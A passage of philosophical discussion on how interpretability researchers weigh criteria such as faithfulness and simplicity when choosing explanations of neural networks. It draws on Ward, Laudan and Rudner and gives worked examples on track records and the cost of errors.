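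In *Epistemic Values in Feature Importance Methods* (2021), Leif Hancox-Li and Elizabeth Kumar apply feminist ideas of this kind to feature importance methods, which include many of the attribution methods that data scientists use. They examine the unstated values that researchers build into these methods, and recommend paying more attention to social context, to what people in less powerful positions know, and to interactive explanations. In the refused loan example, the applicant may be the only person who knows that the reported utilisation is wrong, so a notice that lets applicants question each factor could reveal an error that the lender would miss.

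A lender that wants to help applicants correct mistakes has a reason to value an explanation they can question, even if another method matches the model slightly better. One could object that an applicant's knowledge bears on whether the data are right, not on whether an attribution matches the model, since an attribution can be perfectly faithful to a model that received the wrong figure. That is fair if faithfulness is the only criterion, but Hancox-Li and Kumar's recommendations seem more relevant to what explanations are for.

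Ward asks whether disagreements about criteria show that science depends on moral, social or political values. Ward accepts the weaker argument for this, that such values often influence how scientists apply the criteria, and cites historical studies of how sexist assumptions entered science through apparently neutral standards. But Ward rejects the stronger argument, that these values are unavoidable because only they can settle what the criteria leave open.

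Her main example comes from research on animal minds. Suppose a monkey hides food where another monkey can't see it. Some psychologists think the simplest explanation is that the first monkey learned to put food there because it was rewarded for doing so, since this assumes only basic abilities. Others think it is simpler to suppose that monkeys understand what others see, because this avoids assuming a large gap between monkeys and humans. A psychologist who prefers the first kind of simplicity could defend that preference by showing that it has led to theories that make successful predictions. This defence appeals to evidence and to another scientific criterion, not to a moral view about animals.

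Ward also does not think that moral or social values must even influence the choice. A researcher may use the field's standard accuracy measure without considering another. Similarly, an interpretability researcher could report faithfulness at a particular circuit size because earlier papers did.

A defender of the stronger argument could ask why successful predictions should count for so much, and then question each answer in the same way. Ward replies that nobody has shown that this chain of questions must end in a moral or social value. That leaves open whether it sometimes does, and she recommends looking at each case. The two disputes in this section differ on this point. Makelov, Wu and their colleagues can make their whole argument about GPT-2 small without mentioning a social goal. Google DeepMind's team openly chooses its research by what would help make AGI safe, so its justification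 includes a value that isn't purely scientific.

Ward also disputes Schindler's conclusion that scientists largely agree on how to rank the criteria, because the survey compared group averages, which can match even if people within each group disagree. Among natural scientists, 48% agreed that it is unacceptable for a theory to conflict with any of the relevant data, and 44% disagreed. Among social scientists, 29% agreed and 60% disagreed. Half of the natural scientists would accept some conflict with the data if a theory unified phenomena that had seemed unrelated, and 35% would not. These answers support Kuhn's view that scientists who share criteria still weigh them differently.

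### Can a track record correct a weight?

The philosopher Larry Laudan argued that scientists can revise their criteria based on what they learn. In Ward's account of his view, facts, methods and criteria support and correct one another, and none is the final authority. For example, scientists can reject a criterion that proves impossible to meet, or give more weight to one that their best theories satisfy.

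In interpretability, for example, a Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged its progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. The autoencoders improved by that measure, but the team found it hard to say what the improvement meant. The team then tested them on particular tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built from sparse, interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were more useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for. The team therefore made them a lower priority and now gives less weight to reconstruction error as a sign of progress.

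Researchers could test weightings more systematically by collecting past cases in which two weightings would have chosen different explanations, then checking which explanation did better on inputs that nobody had used at the time. Suppose the explanation favoured by a weight of 0.8 on faithfulness did better in 14 of 20 such cases. This would be only modest evidence for 0.8, because a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 6% of the time if the two weightings were equally good. Interpretability has few disputes that researchers regard as settled, so even 20 suitable cases might be hard to find.

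A track record also needs a definition of success. Someone who counts correct predictions on new inputs will probably weight faithfulness heavily, while someone who counts how often engineers managed to use an explanation may give more weight to simplicity. Gao could accept all of Google DeepMind's results on sparse autoencoders and still say that the tasks measured short-term usefulness. The two sides would then be arguing about which successes matter, a more specific question than how much weight each criterion deserves in general.

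The record may also go out of date. A weighting that worked for GPT-2 small might work badly for models that reason at length and use tools. Google DeepMind's team cites this kind of change as one reason to study recent models, while Gao cites it as a reason to look for knowledge that doesn't depend on the details of current models.

### The cost of being wrong

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists should require stronger evidence for a claim when the consequences of a mistake would be worse. For example, they should require stronger evidence that a drug is free of a poisonous ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. If he is right, the harm a mistake could cause is a legitimate reason to give faithfulness more weight.

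In some cases researchers can calculate that weight. Suppose explanation A wrongly predicts a network's behaviour on 5% of inputs and explanation B on 20%, and using A on 1,000 inputs takes 30 more hours of work. A avoids 150 errors, so it is worth the extra work if avoiding each error is worth more than 12 minutes. B may be the better choice for a network that recommends films, but it would be hard to justify for one that reads medical scans. Two people who accept these figures can disagree only about how much work avoiding an error is worth.

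Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied to Rudner that scientists don't have to accept or reject claims. They can report how probable a claim is and leave the decision to whoever bears the consequences. Researchers who study networks could likewise publish faithfulness and simplicity scores for each explanation without saying which is best. This is good practice when different people will use an explanation for different purposes. But researchers have to choose which inputs to test and what to substitute for ablated activations before they have scores to report, and how harmful an error would be may affect those choices too.

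The consequences of error are a reason to rely on one explanation instead of another, but not to believe it. An explanation is no more faithful when applied to medical scans than to films. If a company would lose money by admitting that its model is biased, that doesn't make an explanation that hides the bias more accurate.

An average faithfulness score can also be the wrong measure when some errors matter more than others. Suppose a model behaves dangerously on 100 of 1,000 inputs, and engineers use an explanation to predict which ones. One explanation misses 40 of the dangerous cases and raises 10 false alarms, and another misses 5 and raises 75. The first makes 50 errors and the second makes 80, so the first is more accurate. But if missing a dangerous case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and each false alarm counts as 1, the first explanation's errors total 410 and the second's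 total 125. The second is better whenever a miss is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm.
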